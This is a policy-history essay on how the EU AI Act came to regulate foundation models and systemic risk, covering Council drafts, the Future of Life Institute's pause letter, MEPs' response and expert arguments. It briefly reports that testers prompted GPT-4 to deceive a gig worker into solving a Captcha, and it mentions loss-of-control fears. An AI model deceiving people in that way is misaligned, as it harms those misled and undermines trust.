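# Foundation models and systemic risk in the European Parliament's 2023 position on the AI Act

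## The AI Act before ChatGPT: a law organised by use

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, puts safety duties on AI products for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, and imposes few or no duties on most other software. It also has a chapter, absent from the Commission's proposal, for companies that make large general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position with duties for the makers of what it called foundation models, and by December 2023 negotiators had turned those duties into a two-tier regime. The upper tier is for models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

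The Parliament's 2023 text defines a *foundation model* as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. The final law instead uses the term *general-purpose AI model*, which it distinguishes from a *general-purpose AI system*, a usable product built on such a model. For example, ChatGPT is a system built on models such as GPT-4. The drafts of 2021 and 2022 used "general purpose AI system" for both. A *provider* is the company or person that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. A *downstream provider* builds someone else's model into its own AI system. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

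### How an EU law is made

The Commission normally has the sole right to propose an EU law. Its proposal goes to the Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. Each may amend the text, which becomes law only if both accept the same wording. This can take up to three rounds, called readings, but the Council of the EU reports in *The ordinary legislative procedure* that more than 85% of laws pass at the first reading or early in the second.

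Inside the Council, a working party of national experts examines the text first, followed by the member states' ambassadors and then the ministers. The country holding the six-month rotating Presidency chairs the discussions and writes the compromise drafts. When the governments agree, they can adopt a "general approach" to inform the Parliament of their political position before the formal reading.

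The two sides then settle most of their differences in trilogues, closed meetings of Parliament, Council and Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, as Del Monte (2025) notes in *Understanding trilogue*, yet the institutions held 973 of them between 2019 and 2024. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise. The rapporteur, the member (MEP) in charge of the bill, leads the Parliament's team, and shadow rapporteurs follow the bill for the other political groups.

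Two parliamentary committees shared responsibility for the AI Act: Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) names their rapporteurs as Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, for LIBE. The two rapporteurs published a joint draft report in April 2022. Three more committees, for legal affairs, industry and culture, had a say in parts of the text.

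### The Commission's design and the model that escapes it

The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Most of its duties applied to high-risk systems. A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside certification, such as a medical device, or if its purpose was listed in Annex III. Its provider had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, check that the system complied before selling it, and monitor it afterwards.

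Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* presents this approach as ordinary product safety law, and as a way to be proportionate, since duties arise only where a high risk to safety or fundamental rights is likely.

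Take a company that sells software for sorting job applicants' CVs, which the European Commission's *AI Act* web page still gives as an example of a high-risk use. The company's own brochure describes a recruitment tool, so the full set of duties applies. Now take GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI offered it for more or less anything a customer might want to do with text. If no instruction or brochure names recruitment, or any other purpose on the list, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system and OpenAI owes none of the high-risk duties. (A chatbot's provider would still have had to make sure that people knew they were talking to a machine, but that was a light duty.)

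Suppose a small firm builds a CV sorter on GPT-3. Under the proposal, the firm would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to answer for the quality of training data that OpenAI collected and the firm has never seen. The proposal addressed this situation only in recital 60, a passage in the preamble, under which suppliers of components such as "pre-trained models" should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers and users. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty by itself.

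Under its own proposal, the Commission could later have added systems to Annex III, but only those "intended to be used" in one of the eight areas already listed there. A model with no particular intended use would have stayed outside the annex however many entries the Commission added.

### Three Presidencies, three answers

Slovenia held the Presidency in the second half of 2021 and produced the first draft to deal with general-purpose AI by name. That draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) of 29 November, added an Article 52a. The article made explicit that placing a general-purpose system on the market would not in itself bring the system under the Act, because such a system has no intended purpose in the legal sense. Whoever gave it a regulated purpose, or integrated it into a system with one, would count as the provider. Responsibility would therefore fall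 on, for example, a small firm that used a general-purpose system to build a CV sorter.

France, which took over in January 2022, went the other way. Its draft of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), deleted Article 52a and put three new articles, 4a to 4c, in its place. The stated reason was a fairer division of duties along the value chain, the line of companies between the developer of a model and its final user. Under Article 4b, a general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, had to meet requirements of its own:

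- risk management
- data governance
- technical documentation
- most of the rules on information for users
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Two of the ordinary high-risk requirements, automatic logging and human oversight, were missing. Providers would assess their own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years, and give downstream providers the information they needed, subject to trade-secret protection. These duties would apply even if the developer supplied only a pre-trained model that a customer would then fine-tune.

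A provision near the end of Article 4b in the French text requires references to a system's intended purpose in the high-risk rules to be read as references to its *possible* use as a high-risk system. This dealt with the GPT-3 problem directly. But the only possible uses that counted were those the Act already classed as high-risk, so the draft reached general-purpose models only through that list. For example, a model's being very good at producing spam did not in itself create any duty.

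Article 4b also had two exceptions. It did not apply to small and medium-sized enterprises or, under Article 4c, to a provider that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it failed if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. An authority that read this last condition strictly would have denied the exception to almost any widely available language model, since some customer will always ignore the instructions. Under a looser reading, one sentence in the terms of use would have been enough to qualify.

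In the second half of 2022, the Czech Presidency kept this structure but delayed the application of its requirements. Its third draft, which the Council of the EU (2022) discussed in September, reworked the first paragraph of Article 4b to tailor the requirements to general-purpose systems. In the final version, all the high-risk requirements applied in principle, including the two that France had left out, but they would not bind anyone until the Commission had adopted implementing acts. These are rules on how to apply a law, and a committee of member states votes on them. The acts were to "specify and adapt" the requirements in view of technical feasibility, the value chain and the market, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt them.

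At the end of 2022, the Council's position left the Commission to decide later what the maker of a general-purpose model must do. The duty to cooperate with downstream providers did not have to wait for the Commission's implementing acts, although the Commission could also regulate what information providers had to share. The Council kept the exception for providers that excluded all high-risk uses. It defended the delay by arguing that implementing acts would leave the member states "the final say" on how the requirements applied. The delay also meant that governments did not have to guess in 2022 what data governance should mean for a model with thousands of uses, but it left developers and their customers unable to learn from the Act what it would require of them.

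The ambassadors approved this text unanimously on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ministers adopted it unchanged on 6 December.

### What outside groups asked for

Pressure to cover general-purpose AI began well before that. The most persistent advocate was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies and later published the March 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training. According to a reader's summary, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, FLI's August 2021 comments on the proposal asked the EU to consider the "full (and future) risks of AI" and used GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence as an example. FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, published in March 2022, covered ten topics, starting with general-purpose systems.

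The fullest statement of the case for covering general-purpose systems is the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022). Its main argument, much of it taken from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, is that if the Act leaves out the original developer, every downstream company has to make the model comply by itself. For a start-up, that may be too expensive or technically impossible. Even if the developer helps, the start-up is fully responsible for damage and has no proper means of redress against the company whose model caused it. ALLAI concluded that leaving general-purpose systems out could harm European innovation, the opposite of the usual industry argument.

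FLI also argued that because most applied language products were built on a few general-purpose systems, "a single failure could affect hundreds of downstream AI applications". A bias in the base model could appear in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots at once, and the small companies using the model might be the first to discover it. Developers could not always foresee what their systems would be able to do. GPT-3, for example, had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. The final law's definition of systemic risk contains something close to FLI's idea of one flaw spreading along the value chain.

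FLI also drafted articles, which were stricter than anything the Council wrote. The Council's definition covered systems "intended by the provider" to perform generally applicable functions, while FLI's covered any system "able to" perform them, so that developers could not avoid the rules by describing their products narrowly. FLI's articles would have required developers to assess foreseeable misuse, look regularly for new risks, register their systems in an EU database and, before release, undergo an assessment involving an independent body, whereas France accepted self-assessment. FLI offered no exception for developers who ruled out high-risk uses. It numbered its articles 4a to 4c, as France did in the same month, but this is poor evidence that either influenced the other, because FLI reported that France was already considering a move to Article 4a.

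FLI's May 2022 paper does not discuss catastrophe. The harms it describes are bias, extremist content, leaks of personal data and dangerous advice from a chatbot, and FLI argued for a product safety law that also covers developers. FLI included a graph of the computation used to train well-known systems and remarked on the rising trend, but did not propose training compute as a test of which models the law should cover.

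Other groups also made the case about responsibility. In spring 2022, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of FLI argued in Euractiv that even the first Council draft failed to address the harms of these systems (Shrishak and Uuk (2022), *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*). In October 2022 ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, signed an open letter asking for duties on developers before their systems reach the market. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reproduces the letter's reasoning that developers and users should share responsibility according to their control and resources, and that the developers were a handful of very rich companies.

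BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, disagreed. Its statement of 30 November 2022 praised parts of the Council's work but objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". This is a fair description of the 2021 proposal, because if risk comes from use, a model without a use has no risk to regulate. FLI and ALLAI thought that some risks were already in the model when the downstream company received it, and that only the developer could find and fix them. They seem to be right on that narrower point, since a firm that rents access to GPT-3 cannot inspect or change its training data. Even so, some high-risk requirements may not suit a model with no fixed use, and the Czech draft had left that question to the Commission.

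The Parliament had not yet settled the matter. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, had suggested a version of FLI's definition in his draft opinion for the legal affairs committee. Benifei and Tudorache's draft report did not make developers of general-purpose systems responsible as providers, which Shrishak and Uuk criticised in the passage quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI* (2022). Article 28b, the article on foundation models that the Parliament eventually adopted, did not yet exist. When the ministers met in December, IMCO and LIBE expected to vote on their joint report in the first quarter of 2023.

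## ChatGPT, the pause letter and the MEPs' reply, November 2022 to April 2023

In November 2022 the Parliament's negotiators expected to finish by spring. Members had tabled more than 3,300 amendments, but Kai Zenner, who ran Axel Voss's office, thought the committees would vote by mid-March and the full Parliament by the end of that month (Bracy, *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations*, 2022). Members were still arguing about the definition of AI, facial recognition in public places and the powers of a future European AI board.

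Bracy's list of disputes does not include general-purpose AI, though the subject was not new. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, traces the Parliament's debate about it back to the summer of 2022, and Mozilla (2022) compared rival definitions in a brief that November. But the Parliament had no text on it. According to Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report*, the rapporteurs' joint report contained no amendments on general-purpose AI.

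OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Two German members gave ChatGPT-drafted speeches in the Parliament to argue that it should be regulated. Volpicelli (2023) reported this in Politico under the headline *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*. The headline was a little unfair to the Council, because the member states had been debating such systems before ChatGPT existed, as MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* pointed out. It described the Parliament more accurately, since members were close to voting on a draft that said almost nothing about systems like ChatGPT.

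In mid-February the negotiators met for five hours in Strasbourg but did not reach agreement. Cyprus Mail's *As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes Benifei complaining that he had to talk to some 20 MEPs every time. The March vote did not take place.

### From text generators to general-purpose AI

The rapporteurs' first idea was to add an entry to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* (2023), a post by lawyers at Covington, quotes the entry from a draft dated 15 February. The entry covered systems that generate, "on the basis of limited human input", complex text that would falsely appear to be authentic and written by a person. The examples were news articles, opinion articles, novels, scripts and scientific papers. A neighbouring entry dealt with deepfakes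 of real people.

The entry exempted systems used *exclusively* for text that a human reviews and for which a person or company is liable or has editorial responsibility. A newspaper with an in-house writing tool could have relied on this exemption, but OpenAI could not, since it cannot know whether each of its millions of users checks the text before publishing it. In practice the entry would have made ChatGPT a high-risk system, subject to all the high-risk duties, because of what some people might do with its output.

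Voss objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". He had a point, since most people who asked ChatGPT for a birthday poem or a summary were not deceiving anyone. The entry also poorly matched what was new about the technology, because it covered deceptive text but not, for instance, a model's ability to write malicious code.

Some companies told lawmakers that their in-house guidelines were enough, and even suggested an opt-in clause that would let firms decide whether the Act applied to them. Microsoft told the Commission in March that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. OpenAI had made the same argument to the EU shortly before it released ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 67 meetings between MEPs and outside groups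 on AI in March, the most of any month in 2023. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP who was negotiating for the Greens, recalled that members of Microsoft's ethics team pressed her for voluntary commitments instead of binding ones.

Tudorache told Reuters in February that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator," he said in the interview, which Coulter and Mukherjee recalled two months later in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. His comment on coverage is odd, because his own drafts that month listed text generators as high-risk. He may have meant that adding them to an annex did not amount to rules for the technology, and no such rules existed yet. Sasdelli's *Artificial intelligence*, an update from the law firm Bird & Bird, described the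 Parliament as "still working on a possible text" for general-purpose AI. The rapporteurs circulated new compromises at the end of February, and IAPP's *Co-rapporteurs circulate latest AI Act compromises* (2023) listed their topics as banned practices, high-risk duties, test environments for companies and the AI office.

The text arrived on 14 March, by coincidence the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI*, summarised it for Fortune the next day from Euractiv's reporting. The rapporteurs' definition of general-purpose AI covered any system that a developer had trained on broad data at scale and designed for "generality of output", provided that others could adapt it to many different tasks. They proposed that its provider should:

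- submit to external audits of the system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how far people can understand why it gives the answers it does)
- document the risks it could not mitigate
- identify and reduce biases in the training data

A company that distributed or deployed such a system and substantially modified it would count as the provider of a high-risk system. Meyer presumed that this would apply to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner.

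The Council's test was whether a system might end up in a high-risk use. The March definition did not mention uses. It described how a developer trains a system and how widely others can adapt it, so a developer could not avoid the definition by ruling out recruitment in its terms of service. It also included predictability, which is much more relevant to a model whose makers discover its abilities after training than to a CV sorter.

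### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) bears the date 22 March, eight days after the rapporteurs' proposal. The press took it up a week later. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May there were 27,565. FLI's staff wrote it in consultation with experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. (Pranksters added some false names early on, because the letter leaked before FLI was ready.)

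The pause letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under its proposal, labs could keep selling their existing systems, and other AI research could continue.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described the labs as locked in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that no one, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which followed on 31 March, suggested that the labs might want a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to keep training. If they all stopped together, the pressure would ease. That was why FLI demanded that the pause be public, verifiable and binding on all the key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly.

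A race between labs would not by itself justify a pause, since phone makers race too. The case for one also depends on the claim that labs cannot predict what their next models will be able to do, whereas a phone maker knows roughly what its next phone will do. FLI was worried about larger models with "emergent capabilities", abilities that appear as a model grows although nobody designed them. If a lab cannot predict these abilities, a safety check just before release may come too late, and training becomes the natural point at which to intervene. FLI's FAQ cited two warning signs from existing systems. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing drugs could generate biochemical weapons, and OpenAI's documentation described how testers could prompt GPT-4 to trick a gig worker into solving a Captcha, the test websites use to keep out bots.

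FLI concluded from this that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that greater potential effects require more confidence. In support, it cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. FLI wrote, "That point is now."

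The letter called for the labs and independent experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is very high for a technology that nobody can predict. In a footnote, FLI cited the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but they require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", a much lower standard. The letter also left open who would judge whether the labs had met the standard, and what would happen if they had not met it after six months. FLI conceded in the FAQ that the work would "undoubtedly take longer".

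The letter was also vague about what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI said that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. EU negotiators adopted a similar test at the end of the year. But in March FLI proposed the idea as a way to define a pause and did not specify a threshold, and the Parliament's negotiators did not take it up in April.

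The letter ended with longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Several would have been familiar in Brussels, where FLI had been lobbying for two years.

### The call to action of 17 April

The Parliament's negotiators had rejected a moratorium by 13 April, according to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023). On the same day, a group of experts published their own appeal for strict rules on general-purpose AI, which Hendrix (2023) covered in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. On 17 April, 12 MEPs replied publicly to FLI.

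Their letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, came from MEPs who were writing the Parliament's text, but it was not an official act of the Parliament. The signatories were the two rapporteurs, eight shadow rapporteurs, and the members in charge of the industry and culture committees' opinions. They came from five political groups, from the Greens to the national conservatives of the ECR. No one from The Left or the far-right Identity and Democracy group signed.

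The MEPs began their letter by admitting that progress had been "faster and more unpredictable than policy-makers around the world have anticipated". They were now convinced that the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which was meant to cover specific high-risk uses, needed a "complementary set of preliminary rules" for powerful general-purpose systems that people can easily adapt to many purposes. Those rules were to cover development as well as deployment.

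The MEPs shared some of the concerns in FLI's letter and agreed with its "core message", but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", which they did not identify. FLI had asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda and take all the jobs, and whether humanity should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The MEPs probably meant the last of these, which would be an unusual subject for a product safety law.

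FLI put a demand to stop training at the top of its letter. The MEPs instead described the core message as a need for "significant political attention" to the rapid evolution of powerful AI, which almost anyone could agree with, including a company that had just declined to pause.

The MEPs promised to include rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" in the AI Act, to steer very powerful AI in a direction that was "human-centric, safe, and trustworthy". They asked Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on principles for developing, controlling and deploying such systems. They wanted the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a regular meeting of senior officials from both sides, to prepare the summit's agenda. They also asked democratic countries to think about systems of oversight, and other countries, "including non-democratic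 ones", to show restraint. They called on AI companies to make their models safer, talk more openly to regulators and "maintain control over the evolution" of what they were building.

The MEPs adopted FLI's urgency and some of its concern about control. They wrote that "inaction" could widen the gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it". But they asked companies to keep AI under control while continuing to develop it, whereas FLI had wanted companies to stop until they could show that they had it under control.

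A moratorium also faced a legal obstacle that the MEPs did not mention. The Parliament's draft of 15 February excluded research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. That exclusion would have covered training GPT-5 in a Californian data centre until OpenAI offered the result in Europe. Halting training would have required a different kind of law, probably a US one.

TNW reported that the MEPs had found some of FLI's statements "unnecessarily alarmist", a harsher phrase that does not appear in their letter. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was FLI's president, did not seem to mind. "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing," he told Reuters, in a report that The Jerusalem Post carried. He was "delighted" by the reply and said that a key goal of the letter had been to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". He had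 achieved that goal, which was much smaller than stopping GPT-5, in under a month.

### How much of the text came before the letter

Also on 17 April, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies with generative AI systems should disclose the copyrighted material they had used in training. Voss wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission first, which the others rejected as too restrictive. A political meeting on 19 April that was meant to finalise the whole agreement became a technical discussion of general-purpose AI, and the committees postponed the vote planned for 26 April. A revised text on 20 April gave foundation models stricter rules than other general-purpose AI, as Euractiv reported in *MEPs close in on rules for general purpose AI, foundation models* (2023). The groups reached a deal on 27 April.

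The dated drafts and reports do not support the idea that Musk and the other signatories frightened the Parliament into regulating. A reader could easily get that impression from Coulter and Mukherjee's account alone, which describes these events as 11 days in which a small group of politicians "hammered out" the new rules.

| Provision | Earliest dated trace | Before or after 22 March |
|---|---|---|
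| Text generators as a high-risk category | Draft of 15 February (Inside Privacy) | Before |
| Definition by broad training data, generality of output and adaptability | 14 March (Meyer) | Before |
| External audits, documentation of remaining risks, checks for biased data | 14 March (Meyer) | Before |
| Disclosure of copyrighted training material | 17 April (Coulter and Mukherjee) | After |
| Foundation models as a separate category with stricter duties | 17 to 20 April (the call to action; Euractiv) | After |

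Most tellingly, the text of 14 March defined "general purpose AI" in almost exactly the words the Parliament later adopted for "foundation model". It also contained the main duties, at least in outline. ChatGPT is the most likely reason Tudorache changed his mind between his February interview and the middle of March, as FLI had not yet published its letter.

Some of what came afterwards has little to do with FLI either. Its letter does not mention copyright or freedom of expression. According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the one significant change of the last days was that generative models would have to respect freedom of expression. The origin of the separate category for foundation models is harder to judge. The category fits FLI's focus on a few very powerful systems, but it also suited those who did not want every general-purpose system treated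 as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory credits the change to the lobbying of March. Svenja Hahn, who negotiated for the liberals, praised the compromise as "innovation-friendly" because it did not classify these models as high-risk. The dates are consistent with either explanation, and both may be partly right.

It is not clear that the letter sped up the Parliament's work. On 22 March, the date on FLI's letter, Agence Europe (2023) reported that the negotiators had already discussed 14 sets of compromise amendments and had five more meetings planned by 19 April. After the letter, the committee vote slipped again, from 26 April to 11 May, and Euractiv blamed ChatGPT for the delays.

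The letter's most likely effect was on which law would contain the rules. Mangin noted in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* that some MEPs had favoured a separate law for general-purpose AI. That would have meant waiting for a new Commission proposal, with European elections due in 2024. FLI's letter gave negotiators from five groups an occasion to promise publicly that the rules would be in the AI Act. Ten days later, all the groups accepted a compromise that kept the promise, and Tudorache said he was "positively surprised" by how easily they had agreed.

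## What experts told the Parliament about general-purpose and catastrophic risk

Several of the experts who argued about general-purpose AI in spring 2023 had addressed the Parliament a year earlier. On 21 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, IMCO and LIBE held a three-hour public hearing on the AI Act. The European Parliament's minutes, *Minuti Laqgħa tal-21 ta' Marzu 2022* (2022), list seven speakers: Catelijne Muller, the president of ALLAI; Max Tegmark, the president of FLI; Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist; Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS; and one speaker each from a German digital industry association, the digital rights group EDRi and the Commission. Both rapporteurs took part, as did Eva Maydell and Marcel Kolaja, who were in charge of the industry and culture committees' opinions. So at least four of the twelve MEPs who replied to FLI in April 2023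 had attended a hearing with its president the year before.

The minutes give only the experts' names. The best account of what they said is FLI's own, in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), though FLI had an interest in the outcome. Tegmark, speaking by video link, told the committees that the Act was not future-proof. His main proposal was to apply Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to general-purpose systems. He said that exempting these systems would shift liability from the American or Chinese firms that own them to the European companies that use them. Russell said that many AI researchers found the exemption "puzzling", and that it made sense to assess accuracy and fairness "at the source".

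By this account, neither of them told the MEPs that AI might escape human control, although both are well known for saying so. FLI was thinking about catastrophe that month, since the same newsletter described a drug-design experiment in which a slightly altered model found 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. FLI later cited that experiment in support of a pause. But its case to the Parliament was about liability, perhaps because liability fits naturally in a product safety law.

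The hearing alone achieved little. Tudorache told the experts that the Act should be "truly horizontal", applying across all sectors with "as few exclusions as possible". A month later he and Benifei published a draft report with no amendments on general-purpose AI.

In spring 2023, experts gave their views mostly through open letters, policy briefs, journal essays and private meetings with MEPs, which were especially common among companies. Very little of what they said was testimony of this kind. The experts disagreed about what makes a general-purpose model risky, and so about what its developer should have to do.

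### Only the developer can fix the model

At the hearing, Muller compared general-purpose AI to chemicals. She said a manufacturer may not know what its customers will do with a chemical but is still responsible for it. (EU chemicals law requires manufacturers to register their substances and assess the hazards.) According to ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act*, she listed general-purpose AI among several worrying exclusions, along with AI in research and high-risk systems already in use. Renda criticised the Act for assuming "one AI system, one type of risk, one user", when real products pass through many hands.

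Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues (2023) made the argument more fully in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, the experts' appeal of 13 April. The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI, led the work, with co-authors from Mozilla, Yale, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The appeal had 57 signatories, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*.

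Kak and colleagues point out that a downstream firm, such as the maker of a CV sorter, usually cannot inspect the training data behind its product and does not know what the developer left out of its tests. If the law puts all the duties on that firm, the developer earns money from the CV sorter without being responsible for it, and has a good reason to sell models with no stated purpose. The developer's role also continues after the sale, since the customer's product may run on the developer's cloud.

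In the brief, Kak and colleagues compare the Council's exception for developers who exclude all high-risk uses in their instructions to privacy notices. For years companies have obtained "consent" to data collection through notices that hardly anyone reads and that have done little to inform people about what happens to their data. A line in a language model's documentation would probably inform people even less, because a model has many more possible uses than a customer's email address.

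In February, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2023) had described a related problem in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, an essay in *Internet Policy Review*. Nobody fixes the purpose of a general-purpose model in advance, so the contract between developer and customer ends up defining it. OpenAI already had its own list of riskier uses, including healthcare, finance and news, which differed from the Act's, and it imposed extra obligations on customers in those fields. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought such rules useful, but a company writing its own terms will tend to limit its own liability, so they wanted regulators to check whether the terms were fair.

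The remedy is therefore to give developers duties on data, design and testing before release, with no way to opt out. Customers would keep their own duties for the setting in which they use the model. In *AIA topics General Purpose AI*, a policy brief she updated for GPT-4 on 31 March, Muller (2023) wrote that the proposals then in circulation ranged from excluding general-purpose systems completely to giving them a separate status.

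Kak and colleagues overstate the point when they write that harms such as bias and leaks of private information "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". The CV firm can test whether its product ranks women lower than men with the same experience, filter the output or choose another model, but it cannot retrain the model or remove a phone number the model has memorised. The value-chain argument therefore strongly supports duties on data and on sharing information with customers, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a developer should foresee every use of its model.

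### Harms that already exist

The same brief also argues that existing models were already harming people. The models had produced hate speech against religious, racial and sexual minorities, and had reproduced private addresses and medical documents from their training data. Some of the harm came earlier, from how developers collected data. Kak and colleagues give the example of companies that scrape images of faces without consent to build facial recognition tools, which may then misidentify suspects from a racial minority.

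They called such risks "inherently systemic" because they affect individuals and whole populations at once. The final law uses "systemic risk" much more narrowly, for risks specific to the most capable models. Kak and colleagues argued that a model did not have to be advanced to be dangerous. They wanted the law to cover, for instance, ordinary statistical models that someone could adapt to predict health risks from hospital data or to allocate welfare benefits. They therefore recommended the Council's broad definition of general-purpose AI and warned against rules that fitted only chatbots and "the concerns of the day".

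ChatGPT helped draw attention to general-purpose AI, but it did not prompt the experts' interest in the subject. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute says in NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* that the attention to generative AI gave the clause on general-purpose systems "greater visibility", but the exemption would have covered a wide category of AI anyway.

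Kak and colleagues asked for rigorous scrutiny before release but said it would be difficult because no accepted standard of evaluation captured the range of harms. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or images, can also mislead. For example, a facial recognition system may score very well on average but do much worse on racial minorities. Language models had few agreed tests of any kind. Kak and colleagues feared that a law naming particular tests would produce a "superficial checkbox exercise".

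Without agreement on how to test a model, legislators could either impose a general duty to test and leave the methods for later, or wait. The Council had in effect chosen to wait. Kak and colleagues preferred the duty, with civil society and independent researchers helping to work out the methods. That seems the better choice, because a developer that must test its models has a reason to improve the tests. However, the developer cannot know in advance what testing will count as enough.

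The other well-known statement of this position was a reply to the pause letter. FLI had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four responded on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

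They thought the pause letter was wrong to treat the machine as the actor. Attributing the danger to "powerful digital minds", a phrase from the letter that they quote in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, makes the company that trained the model look almost like another potential victim. A regulator knows whom to fine if the danger comes from a company's decision to release a biased system. They also thought the letter advertised the technology by exaggerating its powers.

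Part of the reply was about FLI itself. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* notes that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, and quotes Mitchell's complaint that the letter set priorities that suited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The four authors also described FLI as "longtermist", in a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes. Longtermists think that improving the very distant future is a moral priority now. The reply offers less on whether FLI's claims about AI are true, which is a separate question from who funds it or what philosophy it holds. But Mitchell also asked what exactly counts as "more powerful than GPT-4", a practical question that any legislator would have had to answer.

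### Systems that nobody can predict or control

Tegmark, Russell and Yoshua Bengio warned of catastrophe. Their main text that spring was FLI's pause letter, on which FLI had consulted Russell and Bengio. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces its central question: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In July, Russell gave his own version in written testimony to the US Senate, saying that his research over the last decade had been about how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (full text in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023)).

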